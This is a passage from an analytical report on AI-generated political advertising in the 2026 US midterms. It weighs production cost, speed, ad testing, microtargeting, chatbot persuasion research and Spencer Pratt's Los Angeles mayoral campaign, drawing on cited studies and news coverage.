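A candidate with $20,000 can't buy a $30,000 production, so for the smallest campaigns the real alternatives to an AI-generated ad are leaflets, phone calls and knocking on doors. Naffis says a state assembly candidate with a total budget of $200,000 often could not justify the cost of producing two television spots. At Vangelakos's prices, two spots would cost $40,000 to $60,000, or 20% to 30% of that budget, before either aired. Naffis, who has a product to sell, concedes in Campaigns & Elections that access does not guarantee results.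 In his experience, the small campaigns that struggle tend to spread too little money over too large an area.

Some very small campaigns have used the technology. In autumn 2025, three Republican-endorsed candidates in a school board race near Columbus, Ohio, released AI-generated clips of their opponents saying outrageous things, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. All three lost, but that is little evidence of whether the clips worked. School board candidates would be very unlikely to pay for actors and a set to make such clips.

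Gueorguieva and colleagues found that challengers used AI more than incumbents did. Challengers usually have less money, so this also fits the cost explanation, but only loosely, because the study did not cover video.

### Large television buys

Most of the money on the Wesleyan list was not in buys of this size. Greenwood reports 220 ads and $137 million in placement, or about $620,000 per ad. The average was about $600,000 for the 33 ads in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and a little under $490,000 for the 164 ads the project had found by September. At the October average of about $620,000, saving $28,000 on production is worth it only if the ad loses no more than about 4.5% of its effect.

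Many of the ads may have received much less than the average. But if half of the 220 had received $50,000 each, they would account for only 4% of the $137 million. Production cost could therefore be the main reason for most of the ads on the list and still explain very little of the spending.

A sponsor with $1 million cannot tell which side of the 2.8% threshold it is on, because no test it could afford would detect even a 14% shortfall. AI does save money, but at this scale the saving is a weak reason to use it, and the possible loss of persuasive effect is an equally weak reason to avoid it.

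An AI-generated ad saves more if the filmed version would have been expensive. Replacing a $250,000 commercial with a $2,000 AI-generated ad would save about a quarter of a $1 million budget. But few sponsors would face that choice, because those that wanted to save money could make a conventional ad from old clips.

Cost also does not explain why about nine-tenths of the spending was Republican, since both parties can buy the same software. Axios reported that many Democratic operatives worry about privacy and their own jobs, and that 49% of Democratic consultants used AI daily, compared with 64% of Republican ones. For a Democrat, saving money on crews can be a liability. NOTUS reported that when Andrew Cuomo ran an AI-generated ad in the 2025 New York mayoral race, his main opponent, Zohran Mamdani, criticised him for replacing filmmakers.

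### Whether speed matters more than money

Large campaigns may be shorter on time than money. Greenwood says one reason AI tools appeal to them is that the election calendar sets their deadlines. Naffis argues that when a message depends on breaking news, a production company often can't deliver the ad in time.

A quick answer is valuable because an attack can keep working until the other side replies. Suppose a campaign spends $1 million a week on airtime, and an answer to a new attack would be 10% more persuasive than its current ad. Airing the answer five days sooner is worth about $71,000 of airtime (5/7 × $1,000,000 × 10%), or two and a half times the $28,000 saved on production. For a campaign that spends $10,000 a week, the same five days are worth about $700. The 10% is invented, but with a different figure the value of speed would still grow with the budget, while the saving on production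 would stay the same. In principle, then, speed explains the use of AI in large ad buys better than cost does.

Speed should help most at the end of a campaign. In the Republican primary in Kentucky's fourth congressional district, almost $10 million of the $33 million in ad spending came in the final week, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. A reply to any of those ads would have come too late if it took a week to film. Kalla and Broockman found that the effects of campaign contact tend to fade, so a delay matters less earlier in the year, and an attack in July may not need a reply at all.

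However, AI saves time only if the reply needs new pictures. An editor can already make one from news clips, a headline and a voice-over without filming. The campaign then has to check the reply, the candidate has to approve it and the station has to accept it, and synthetic pictures do not speed up these steps.

The ads give mixed support to the speed argument. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published a video of an AI-generated Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying a line that the real Schumer had recently given to the news outlet Punchbowl. The video is a good example of how AI can quickly turn recent news into an ad.

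Many of the best-known ads of 2026 used older material, including the Genesis ad and the committee's March ad of James Talarico reading old posts. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of Senator John Cornyn in January, and Cornyn responded with one of his own in March, according to Deseret News. Those two months gave Cornyn's campaign enough time to hire a film crew.

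### Scenes that nobody could film

AI can also produce scenes that no crew could film at any price. Paxton's January video shows Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, then a Democratic candidate for the same seat, and neither would have agreed to take part. The Washington Times (2025) notes that a traditional version of the Schumer ad would have had someone read the quotation aloud. It claims that showing Schumer saying the words has "far greater impact", but gives no measurement.

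Campaigns conventionally create such a scene with animation or a lookalike, which could cost much more than an ordinary shoot. AI saves a great deal of money if the sponsor would otherwise have paid for either. But more often the sponsor would probably have made a plainer ad, and then the low price alone does not justify using AI unless the synthetic scene achieves something the plainer ad would not. The 2020 deepfake experiments found no such advantage over conventional attack ads.

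A low price makes it easier to try strange ideas. In the Republican runoff for lieutenant governor of Alabama, Wes Allen's campaign made an ad in which a talking raccoon, supposedly the pet of his opponent John Wahl, described sleeping in Wahl's bed. The ad failed to catch on, and many people called it "creepy", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). Few clients would risk $30,000 on such an idea, but a $2,000 loss is easier to accept. Once the sponsor buys airtime, the production cost is again a small part of what it could lose.

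### Who keeps the saving

Campaigns usually hire media consultants to make their ads and buy airtime, and the consultants' incentives can differ from the client's. A $28,000 saving is minor for a client with a $1 million budget, but it could be most of the consultants' profit on the job if they no longer have to pay a crew and still charge the old price. Consultants might therefore favour AI in large buys even where it does almost nothing for the client.

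The evidence that AI ads are cheaper to make is thin. Wisecup said of the game-show ad, "It was just the cost of the ad production fee to the client." The super PAC therefore paid FP1's fee and probably avoided a separate bill for actors and a set, so both it and FP1 may have gained. The $12,187.50 in the Michigan filing seems high for a few hours of generating video, but it may also cover scripting, editing and legal review, or more than one ad.

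Outsiders have long struggled to work out consultants' margins. The Center for Public Integrity (2004) traced about $346 million of state party committees' spending in 2001 and 2002 to just 51 consulting firms. It could not determine how much of that money went on to broadcasters, because the firms did not have to disclose it.

Republican clients may be especially easy to overcharge. Research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2019) found that Republican candidates paid more than Democrats to advertise on the same programme, in the same market, on the same date. The researchers concluded that Republican consultants seemed to bargain less hard for their clients. Such weak oversight would make it easier for a firm to keep what AI saves, and it would fit the Republican lead in AI-generated ads. But the study is about the price of airtime and predates these tools, so it is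 circumstantial evidence at best.

Other firms say they share the benefit with clients. Vangelakos describes doing work "quicker and at cost" to win clients who could not have paid before. In Digiday's *As AI alters cost of creative, indie agencies review how they charge*, an executive at the commercial agency Copacino Fujikado says that clients' budgets have held steady while the agency delivers more material. Competition should push political firms to do the same once clients learn how little a synthetic scene costs to make. If agencies' margins did encourage the use of AI in 2026, that incentive will probably be weaker by 2028.

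## The case from volume, testing and targeting: campaigns expect later ads to work better

Saving $28,000 on one ad matters little to a campaign with millions to spend, but the low price also lets it make twenty versions instead of one. Supporters of AI-generated ads can therefore argue that the weak evidence from 2026 reflects an early trial, and that the gain will come when campaigns make many versions, test them and match each one to the voters it suits. Schneier on Security's *AI and Voter Engagement* calls the earliest campaign uses of AI "uninspiring" and argues that AI will transform politics only if it changes how campaigns work. Tom Carroll, whose company Convos sells AI texting to campaigns, thinks personalised outreach will become necessary, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

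People who sell campaign technology have made such promises before. By 2024, Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's Facebook advertising in 2016, was promoting AI to conservative campaigns around the world, according to ABC News' *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads*.

### From one ad to twenty

Suppose a campaign wants to attack an opponent's record on taxes. It generates twenty versions of an ad, with different speakers, scenes and opening lines. It tests each against a placebo (an unrelated video) in a randomised survey and buys airtime for the version that does best. Once the ad is running, the campaign uses responses from new surveys, clicks and messages to revise it, then tests it again.

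AI makes it cheaper to generate and revise the versions, but it does not lower the price of airtime or of real survey respondents.

Campaigns were testing ads before they had AI tools. Hewitt and colleagues report that the testing company Swayable worked in 20 of the 36 toss-up House races before the 2022 election, up from 6 of 30 in 2018, and in every toss-up Senate race in 2020 and 2022. Swayable says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of battleground House campaigns in 2025.

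The candidates in Hewitt and colleagues' archive were all Democrats, whereas Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated ads in 2026. Republicans may well test with other companies, but there is little public evidence that anyone combined mass production with mass testing in the midterms. The Wesleyan researchers' list of 220 ads across 34 states seems too short for campaigns that were making twenty versions of every ad, although the researchers may have counted near-identical versions as one. The midterms therefore seem not to have tested this way of using AI. Whether it would have made much difference depends on how much ads vary in persuasiveness and how well campaigns can identify the better ones.

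### The gain from picking the best version

Choosing among versions of an ad helps only if their effects differ. If the versions' true effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points of vote choice, the best of 5 versions will on average beat the mean by about 1.16*s*, and the best of 20 by about 1.87*s*. Quadrupling the number of versions therefore increases the gain by only about 60%.

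Hewitt and colleagues estimated *s* from Swayable's archive. *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects their 2018 figure from 1.5 to 1.4 points and leaves the others unchanged. With a perfect test, the gains would be:

| Races | *s* | Best of 5 | Best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 1.4 points | 1.63 points | 2.61 points |
| 2020, offices below president | 0.5 points | 0.58 points | 0.93 points |
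| 2020, president | 0.3 points | 0.35 points | 0.56 points |

These gains are large compared with the average effects of 2.3, 1.2 and 0.8 points. But the estimates of *s* are uncertain. For the 2020 races below president, the 95% range is 0 to 0.85 points, so the ads may have differed too little for selecting the best ones to help much.

The figures also describe differences between separately conceived ads. Twenty versions of the same attack, with only the narrator or background changed, would probably differ less. A campaign gets more out of selection if it uses AI to try twenty different ideas, which is harder than generating twenty versions of one.

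### Noisy tests

No campaign observes an ad's true effect. It sees a measured effect, which includes the luck of who happened to be in each group. If *r* is the correlation between measured and true effects, the expected gain shrinks in proportion to it, so that the best-scoring of 20 versions beats the mean by 1.87 × *r* × *s*. When *e* is the standard error of each version's result,

*r* = *s* / √(*s*² + *e*²).

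When support is near 50%, *e* is 50 points divided by the square root of the number of people who see each version. (Noise in the placebo group affects every version equally, so it does not change their ranking.) With 1,000 people per version, *e* is about 1.6 points. If *s* is 0.5, *r* is 0.30, and the expected gain from 20 versions falls from 0.93 points to 0.28.

Making more versions can then do harm, because the campaign has to divide its respondents among them. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at about $2.50 per respondent, so $50,000 pays for 20,000 respondents. The table shows what a campaign could expect from that test if *s* is 0.5. The last column assumes that adjusting for respondents' party and earlier preferences halves the noise.

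| Versions | People per version | Gain with a perfect test | Gain without adjustment | Gain with noise halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 0.58 points | 0.31 points | 0.46 points |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.77 points | 0.31 points | 0.51 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.93 points | 0.28 points | 0.50 points |
| 100 | 200 | 1.25 points | 0.18 points | 0.34 points |

A campaign does worse testing a hundred versions of an ad than testing five, even if the hundred cost nothing to make. Testing in rounds and dropping the weakest versions early helps somewhat, but the number of respondents still limits how many versions the campaign can usefully test.

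Noise also makes the top-scoring ads look better than they are. If 500 people saw each of many equally good ads, chance alone would put the top tenth about 2 to 4 points above the average, depending on how much noise the analysis removed. Swayable argues that the top 10% of the ads it tested show that good messages can persuade on any topic, but unless Swayable corrected for this effect, that group includes many ads that scored well by chance.

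AI might eventually ease the limit on testing by replacing respondents with simulated voters, which the Republican ad maker Trent Wisecup already uses for scripts. A simulation could be useful without being very accurate. For *s* = 0.5, one whose scores had a correlation of 0.3 with ads' true effects would be as good a guide as an unadjusted test with 1,000 people per version, and it could score a hundred versions as easily as five. But even 0.3 may be hard to achieve, because an ad's features predicted its effect poorly in Hewitt and colleagues' archive.

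Clicks cost less to collect than survey answers, but they don't measure whether an ad changes anyone's mind. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) used Facebook's testing tool to choose among ten banners, and between 0.12% and 0.25% of the people reached clicked on each. The best banner got about twice as many clicks as the worst. Facebook's algorithm may show the banners to different kinds of people, so part of that difference could come from the audience.

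### From survey points to votes

The points in these tables are survey effects. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that watching an ad in a survey changes vote choice roughly 100 times as much as a single showing on television. Their simulations therefore start from an outside estimate that television advertising wins one net vote for every $200. They then assume that an ad that performs 50% better than average in a survey also performs 50% better on air.

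On those assumptions, testing gains a Senate campaign with a $1 million media budget about 1,600 votes, after the campaign pays for the tests and the extra ads. A campaign with $5 million gains about 15,200. In a state where five million people vote, those gains are about 0.03% and 0.3% of the votes cast. The paper concludes that campaigns should spend over 10% of their media budgets on experiments, and that testing mostly benefits rich campaigns, because a better ad wins more votes for a campaign that can show it more often.

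We can estimate how much of this AI would add by returning to the $1 million campaign, with an average effect of 1.2 points, *s* of 0.5 and the less noisy test of 20,000 people. A filmed ad costs $15,000 in Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, and $2,000 is a plausible price for an AI-generated one.

| Strategy | Left for airtime | Expected votes gained |
|---|---|---|
| One filmed ad, no test | $985,000 | about 4,900 |
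| Best of 5 filmed ads | $875,000 | about 6,000 |
| Best of 10 AI-generated ads | $930,000 | about 6,600 |

Testing adds about 1,100 votes, and AI adds about 600 more. The 600 would disappear if AI-generated ads were about 9% less persuasive than filmed ones, and the shortfall in the Ipsos consumer study was 14%. The case from volume therefore mostly supports testing, which a campaign can also do with filmed ads.

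It also rests on the assumption that survey effects shrink in proportion when ads go on air. Hewitt and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no one has tested this. An ad could win in the survey and then lose more of its effect on air than its rivals do.

There is better evidence that a ranking of ads holds up for a while. Hewitt and colleagues reanalysed experiments that retested policy ads after six months and found that ads that did well the first time tended to do well again. But what works changes from one election to the next. A campaign that learned in 2026 that, say, cartoon attacks beat realistic ones cannot count on that in 2028. It would keep its software, its staff's experience and its testing routine, which is less than the idea of 2026 as an early trial suggests.

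Better AI models could improve later ads even if campaigns learn nothing from 2026, but that gain may be modest too. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review, describes a study of 24 language models in which larger models wrote more persuasive political messages, but the gains shrank rapidly as model size increased. That study covered text, so it doesn't show how much improvements in AI video would help.

### Matching ads to audiences

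A campaign can show each group the version of an ad that works best on it, instead of showing everyone the version that works best overall. Microtargeting does this for narrow groups chosen using data about them. Broad targeting is much older than microtargeting. *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (2025) reports that John F. Kennedy's campaign sent two million copies of a pamphlet on civil rights to African American churches in 1960.

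The same paper gives a theoretical reason to expect gains from targeting. In its model, a challenger cannot lie but can choose which facts to reveal. In a public campaign, every voter gets the same message, and a fact that attracts voters on the left may repel those on the right. A challenger who knows what each group wants and can speak to each privately can win some elections that would be lost with public advertising. The model shows that targeting can matter, but not how much it does in practice. The advantage also depends on messages staying private, which is unlikely for a striking deepfake once people start sharing it.

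Ben Tappin, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues measured the gain in an experiment published in 2023. They randomly assigned more than 5,000 people to four groups, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The control group saw no persuasive message, the second group saw messages picked at random, the third saw the message that had done best overall in earlier tests, and the fourth saw messages matched to traits such as age, gender and party.

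Matched messages did up to 70% better than the best single message, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). If that carried over to an ad that moves vote choice by 0.8 points, targeting would raise the effect to up to about 1.4 points. But the benefit depended heavily on the issue. Velez and colleagues note that on immigration, only the matched messages clearly moved opinion, while on a universal basic income, even random messages did.

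Matching ads to several voter traits worked no better than matching them to one. "We didn't find much evidence that microtargeting works," David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News. A campaign could get the whole benefit with, for example, one message for each party's voters, which takes two or three ads rather than hundreds.

Language models can go further and write a separate message for every person. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested this in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*. They built a web application that gave people's answers about themselves to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and had it write messages to suit them. The tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 points and the untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported p-value (0.226) implies a 95% range for the benefit of tailoring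 from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, which rules out a large gain for messages of this kind.

Other studies are more favourable. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the research as mixed: some experiments found that messages suited to a person's personality or values beat generic ones, while other large studies found little benefit over a strong generic message. Velez and colleagues describe the effects of microtargeting as modest. Almost all of this work used text, but a personalised video might do better, or it might just unsettle people.

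Campaigns have a lot of data for targeting ads. State registration lists contain each voter's name, address, record of which elections they voted in and, in many states, party registration, but not whom they voted for. Campaigns add consumer data, phone numbers and estimates of how likely each person is to turn out and to support them. Platforms limit how campaigns can use this data. In 2020 Google restricted targeting of US election ads to age, gender, location and the content surrounding the ad. In 2022 Meta removed targeting options based on political beliefs, but campaigns could still upload lists of voters and reach the matching accounts.

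Broadcast television allows less precise targeting, because everyone watching a station in the same area sees the same ad. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) cites estimates that federal and gubernatorial campaigns spent more than $5 billion on television and radio in 2024, compared with $1.3 billion on Meta and Google. Streaming services can send different ads to neighbouring households, so their growth makes targeting more practical. Testing is still an obstacle, because a campaign looking for the best of 20 versions for each of four groups would have only 250 people per version in each group if it split 20,000 respondents in total evenly.

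### AI in conversation

The strongest results for AI persuasion come from chatbots. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people argued for British policy positions in three experiments with about 16,000 text conversations, including neutral chats for comparison. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who had weeks of notice and could win cash prizes. On a 100-point scale of agreement, AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. In another experiment, participants could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

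AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did.

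Five to ten months later, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from talking to a person.

In Velez and colleagues' field experiment, persuasion depended heavily on whether such a conversation happened. Eight weeks of covert argument about a universal basic income moved support by about 1 point, while a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade moved it by 21. The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the subject. Participants whose conversations offered more openings to raise it were no more persuaded.

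Neither the 21-point result nor the 1-point result shows how well AI-generated ads will work. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI wrote roughly 1,900 words in a typical conversation, made about 37 checkable claims and could answer each objection as it arose. A 30-second video has room for about 75 spoken words, enough for only a few claims, and it cannot reply to objections. Synthetic pictures don't change either limit. The 1-point result came from a covert chatbot that had to wait for an opening and hide its purpose, whereas a campaign pays to put its message in front of people and openly seeks their votes.

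Persuasion depends on the subject as well as the format. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) asked experts about an experiment in which a video on an immigration reform moved support for a policy by 16 points straight after viewing. That effect was close to the 21 points for a chat and many times that of a typical candidate ad. People seem much easier to persuade about a policy they have rarely thought about than about a candidate whose party they know.

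### Campaign texting

Campaigns can use conversational AI more directly, by text message. Typically, a campaign sends a mass text, and a chatbot trained on approved material answers anyone who replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns tried this in the midterms, and that the chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia, used one but told CBS of being "personally pretty against AI". Parsi's team wanted to make more voters feel heard than it could reach in person.

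Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that AI models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads did in two survey experiments. Outside a survey, voters have to reply before a conversation can start. KSL reported that a Democratic-aligned group hired Convos to text more than a million voters in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, leading to more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks. That is about one for every hundred people texted. Even if each conversation had the full 21-point effect, which is very unlikely in a contested race, 10,000 of them would yield about 2,100 votes. Chris Taylor, the candidate the group supported, won by a large margin, so the result doesn't show whether the texts mattered.

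Campaigns may find it harder to get replies to their texts. Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* reports that many voters have begun to ignore campaign texts and that Apple now lets phones filter them out of the main inbox. An executive in the article says that some people talk for longer when they know they are texting with AI, but the evidence is only anecdotal. Ordinary texts have small but measurable effects. In the trial reported in Sweeney and Visnaw's *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, 5% of inactive Ohio voters who got one text updated their registration, compared with 4% of those who got none.

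Texting may be more useful to advertisers as a source of information. Carroll says a campaign can use Convos to learn which questions and frustrations come up most often, and these could help it choose the subject of its next ad. But people who reply to political texts are hardly typical voters, so the campaign would still need to test the ad on people who would not have replied.

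## The case from attention: ads aimed at supporters, donors and the press

Some sponsors of AI-generated ads may hope that supporters will share the ads, donors will give money and journalists will write about them, whereas a campaign that tests twenty versions of an ad usually wants the one that wins the most votes. Rahmanan (2026), in *How Political Ads Became More Bizarre Than Ever*, writes that an ad "can succeed as content even when it fails as persuasion". An experiment that records only vote choice would not measure sharing, donations or press coverage.

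In June 2026, a FiftyPlusOne writer suggested that sponsors make these ads mostly so they will spread among online influencers who already like the candidate. That can bring in donations, followers and a bigger national profile. The writer says "I can only speculate here" and relies on one campaign, Spencer Pratt's run for mayor of Los Angeles, which is also the best-documented case.

### The Pratt videos

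Pratt, a Republican who became famous on the reality show *The Hills*, entered the race in January 2026, a year after a wildfire destroyed his house. He had no political experience but more than a million followers on X. His main opponents were the Democratic mayor, Karen Bass, and Nithya Raman, a city councilmember to Bass's left. If nobody won a majority in the June primary, the top two would meet in a November runoff.

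Pratt's first big success of the spring was an ordinary 30-second campaign ad in late April. The Washington Examiner's *Reality star Spencer Pratt racks up cash, endorsements* (2026) describes how the ad cut from his opponents' homes to homeless encampments and fires, then to Pratt in front of a trailer. "This is where I live," he said, although TMZ later reported he was staying at a luxury hotel.

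The best-known AI video followed about a week later. In "LA Is Worth Saving", by the AI filmmaker Charles Curran, Pratt plays Batman and leads residents armed with tomatoes against a decadent royal court, and Bass is made up as the Joker. Curran also made a bedtime story about a monster called Bassura. Damilare Sonoiki, a former writer for *The Simpsons*, made a series of videos, including one in which women leaving a Pilates class guiltily admit to each other that they are voting for Pratt. In another of his videos, fictional Bass voters explain their choice, including one who wants to keep injecting drugs in public parks.

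Pratt's campaign said it had not commissioned the Batman video, according to TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake*, but Pratt reposted it. Bill Scher of the Washington Monthly found that most of the AI videos came from outside the campaign. The one apparent exception was a mock attack ad against Pratt in Bass's style.

Pratt therefore got most of this material for free and only had to decide whether to share it. In Haskell (2026), *LA mayor's race*, Rick Klein of ABC News describes the videos as a different kind of grassroots mobilisation from donating or knocking on doors. Other campaigns would struggle to copy this because they can't count on a filmmaker and a television writer to volunteer.

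### Views, coverage and money

*These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (Schneid, 2026) reports that the Batman video got more than 5 million views on X and the Pilates video nearly 2 million. Pratt's total reach was much larger. *Spencer Pratt’s Viral Campaign Shows the Promise — and Limits — of Social-First Politics* (Falco, 2026) counts 46.7 million views for five of his posts on X, and 2.5 million TikTok followers by the end of the primary. It gives no starting follower count, so it's unclear how many of those followers the campaign gained.

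AI doesn't account for all of those views. Falco identifies only one of the five posts. It dates from 28 April, a week before the Batman video, and got 15.1 million views, about three times as many as the video.

An Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) listed the AI videos as one reason the race drew national attention. Bass had already complained on CNN in May that Pratt's social media had "taken a violent turn", and people online immediately clipped the remark as proof that the videos were working, according to Semafor.

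Campaign contributions came in over the same weeks. The first three rows below are from *Spencer Pratt leads field in mayoral campaign contributions* (2026), the poll figures are from *The Creator of Viral Spencer Pratt Videos Speaks Out* (2026), and the vote shares are from Falco.

| | Pratt | Bass | Raman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised 19 April to 16 May | $2.72 million | $283,000 | $401,000 |
| Total raised by 16 May | $3.26 million | $3.13 million | $931,000 |
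| Of which from other states | about $940,000 | about $940,000 | about $197,000 |
| Change in poll support, March to late May | +8 points | none | +8 points |
| Share of the primary vote | 25.5% | 34.3% | 29.0% |

Pratt raised nearly ten times as much as Bass in those four weeks. More than $671,000 of his total came in gifts of under $100, which means at least 6,700 separate gifts. Bass received less than $2,900 in gifts of that size. One would expect a burst of small donations if online attention was bringing in money.

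But the AI videos were only one possible cause. The Batman video appeared more than halfway through the four weeks, after the trailer ad had gone viral, and a televised debate fell in the same period. Pratt credited the debate, saying in Fox News' *Spencer Pratt blasts failed Democrats on crime, homelessness* (2026), "The reason why all that money was raised, that was right after the debate." He had an obvious reason to prefer that explanation to one about the AI videos, but it is plausible. Semafor also thought the debate had given him good clips that didn't need AI.

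Known donations from other states made up about 29% of Pratt's total, compared with 30% for Bass, so the common picture of Pratt as a candidate with out-of-town money is only partly right. The finance reports don't show where his $671,000 in small gifts came from. If all of it came from other states, the out-of-state share of his total would rise to about half.

### The result

Pratt came third with 217,798 votes, about 30,000 behind Raman, and missed the runoff.

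Raman rose as much in the polls as Pratt did, though she raised about a seventh as much money in the four weeks before mid-May. She avoided AI, and one of her last ads ended with the line "No AI was used in the making of this video." Karen North, a communication professor at the University of Southern California, told Schneid that Pratt owed his rise to his criticism of how the city had handled the fires, not to the AI videos.

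Scher goes further and argues that the videos hurt Pratt. He points out that Rick Caruso, a billionaire with a similar geographical base, won 36% in the 2022 mayoral primary. Falco also finds that Pratt ran about 10 points behind Caruso in comparable precincts. But Caruso had left the Republican Party for the Democrats and spent over $100 million on his campaign, most of it his own, according to ABC News' *The rise and fall of 'The Hills' star Spencer Pratt's improbable campaign* (2026). Republicans are less than 15% of the city's registered voters. The comparison suggests that viral videos didn't make up for Caruso's advantages, but not whether Pratt would have done better or worse without them. Scher concedes that one campaign isn't enough to draw sweeping conclusions.

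Falco also looked for signs that Pratt had brought new voters, especially young ones, into the electorate. Compared with Caruso, Pratt did somewhat better in younger precincts than in older ones, but the difference was small. (Falco's employer, TargetSmart, sells voter data to progressive campaigns, so it has an interest in the conclusion that going viral is no replacement for good targeting.)

### Why millions of views can produce few votes

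The number of views on X can exceed the number of viewers, because one person can see the same post several times. Many viewers also lived outside Los Angeles and could not vote there, and others had already made up their minds. Semafor wrote that Curran's work was impossible to miss for people who followed famous conservatives on X, read the *New York Post* or watched TMZ. That audience is good for raising money but poor for winning over Democrats in Los Angeles.

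A rough calculation shows how few votes the Batman video's 5 million views might have produced. Suppose a million of them came from Los Angeles, which has only about 1% of the country's population, and each came from a different person. About 22% of the city's residents voted in the primary, so roughly 220,000 of those viewers would have been voters. If the video won over 2.3% of them, the highest average effect in the Swayable archive, Pratt would have gained about 5,000 votes. Even if all of those votes had come from Raman, he would have closed only a third of the gap. Viewers may be more likely to vote than other residents, but many of them would have backed Pratt anyway.

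This leaves out the money that attention brings in, which can pay for ads that reach local voters. Pratt barely tried this. He spent at least $500,000 on digital ads and billboards but nothing on local television, and he still had $1.42 million on 16 May, as voters were starting to send in their ballots. Mike Murphy, a veteran Republican consultant, thought spending $1 million or more on media could give Pratt a real edge in reaching the runoff, and wondered why he had not done so a week earlier. At $200 per net vote, the price of television advertising that Hewitt and colleagues assume, the $1.42 million would have bought about 7,000 votes, which is also well short of 30,000 but could have mattered in a closer race.

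Attention to a candidate can even help an opponent. Polls suggested that Pratt would lose a runoff to either Democrat. Raman accused Bass of boosting him to get an easier rival in November, which Bass denied.

Pratt may still have gained personally. The Washington Examiner's *Spencer Pratt's Los Angeles mayoral run ends in defeat* (2026) describes him as one of the most visible advocates for residents rebuilding after the fires. A candidate who wants a media career or another campaign can count that visibility as a success, but donors who wanted a different mayor got much less for their money.

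### Free videos and paid television

Ken Paxton's Genesis ad drew coverage even abroad, and other campaigns in 2026 also got press for AI-generated ads. In New York, Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, circulated AI videos of Governor Kathy Hochul and New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, gardening together while plotting to raise costs. Axios reported that state Democrats asked election officials to investigate one of the campaign's AI ads over allegedly missing labels. That request gave reporters another reason to write about the ad. Blakeman said his ads were clearly labelled satire.

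This kind of coverage has a drawback for the sponsor. Readers of articles about the Genesis ad saw the attack, but they also learned that the footage was synthetic and that some of the wording was not James Talarico's. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to use the real quotations alone.

Campaigns that choose ads for attention may also give up persuasion. Josh Bramlett, an advertising researcher at the University of Alabama, told Rahmanan that a campaign can make dozens of digital versions of an ad and test which gets the most engagement. The most engaging version is not especially likely to win votes. Emotion was a poor predictor of persuasion in the Swayable archive, and Alexander Coppock told her that his own experiments found no correlation between the two.

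If an online video costs $2,000 to make and the candidate posts it for free, a few news stories or a few dozen donations can justify the expense, even if the video persuades nobody.

Large television buys are much harder to explain this way. Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" ad aired only once as a paid commercial and became one of the most famous political ads in American history. A sponsor that wants coverage can air an ad once, or just post it online. Airing it hundreds more times in Ohio or Texas mostly reaches people who live there, and the main reason to pay for that is to influence whether and how they vote. Sponsors spent an average of about $620,000 placing each ad on Wesleyan's October list.

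Attention could still affect what kind of ad a sponsor puts on television. A group that has already decided to spend $1 million on airtime might choose a synthetic scene over old news clips in the hope of also getting free coverage. If the AI-generated ad were 14% less persuasive, like the ads in the Ipsos consumer study, the group would lose the equivalent of $140,000 in airtime, and the coverage would have to be worth at least that much. If the ad were equally persuasive, any useful coverage would be a gain.

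The wish to please supporters may also help explain why so many of the sponsors were Republican, which low production costs don't explain. The Bulwark's *The Slop Doctrine* argues that using AI has become a marker of partisan identity, and that the right has overwhelmingly embraced AI imagery. If so, Republican donors and activists may enjoy these ads partly because they are obviously AI-generated. That would give campaigns a reason to make the ads, but it wouldn't explain the size of the television budgets.

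### Whether an ad paid for itself

Almost any ad gets some views, so a sponsor can always claim afterwards that attention was the goal. Fundraising is easier to check. An ad pays for itself if it brings in more than it costs to make and show, counting only donations the campaign would not have received anyway.

A campaign could test whether an AI-generated video raises more money than an ordinary appeal by sending the video to a random half of its mailing list and the appeal to the other half, then comparing donations over the next few months. The long follow-up matters because some people may just give earlier than they had planned. Using a separate donation link for each ad is simpler, but it misses people who watch the video and give later through the main website, and it credits the ad with gifts from people who would have donated anyway.

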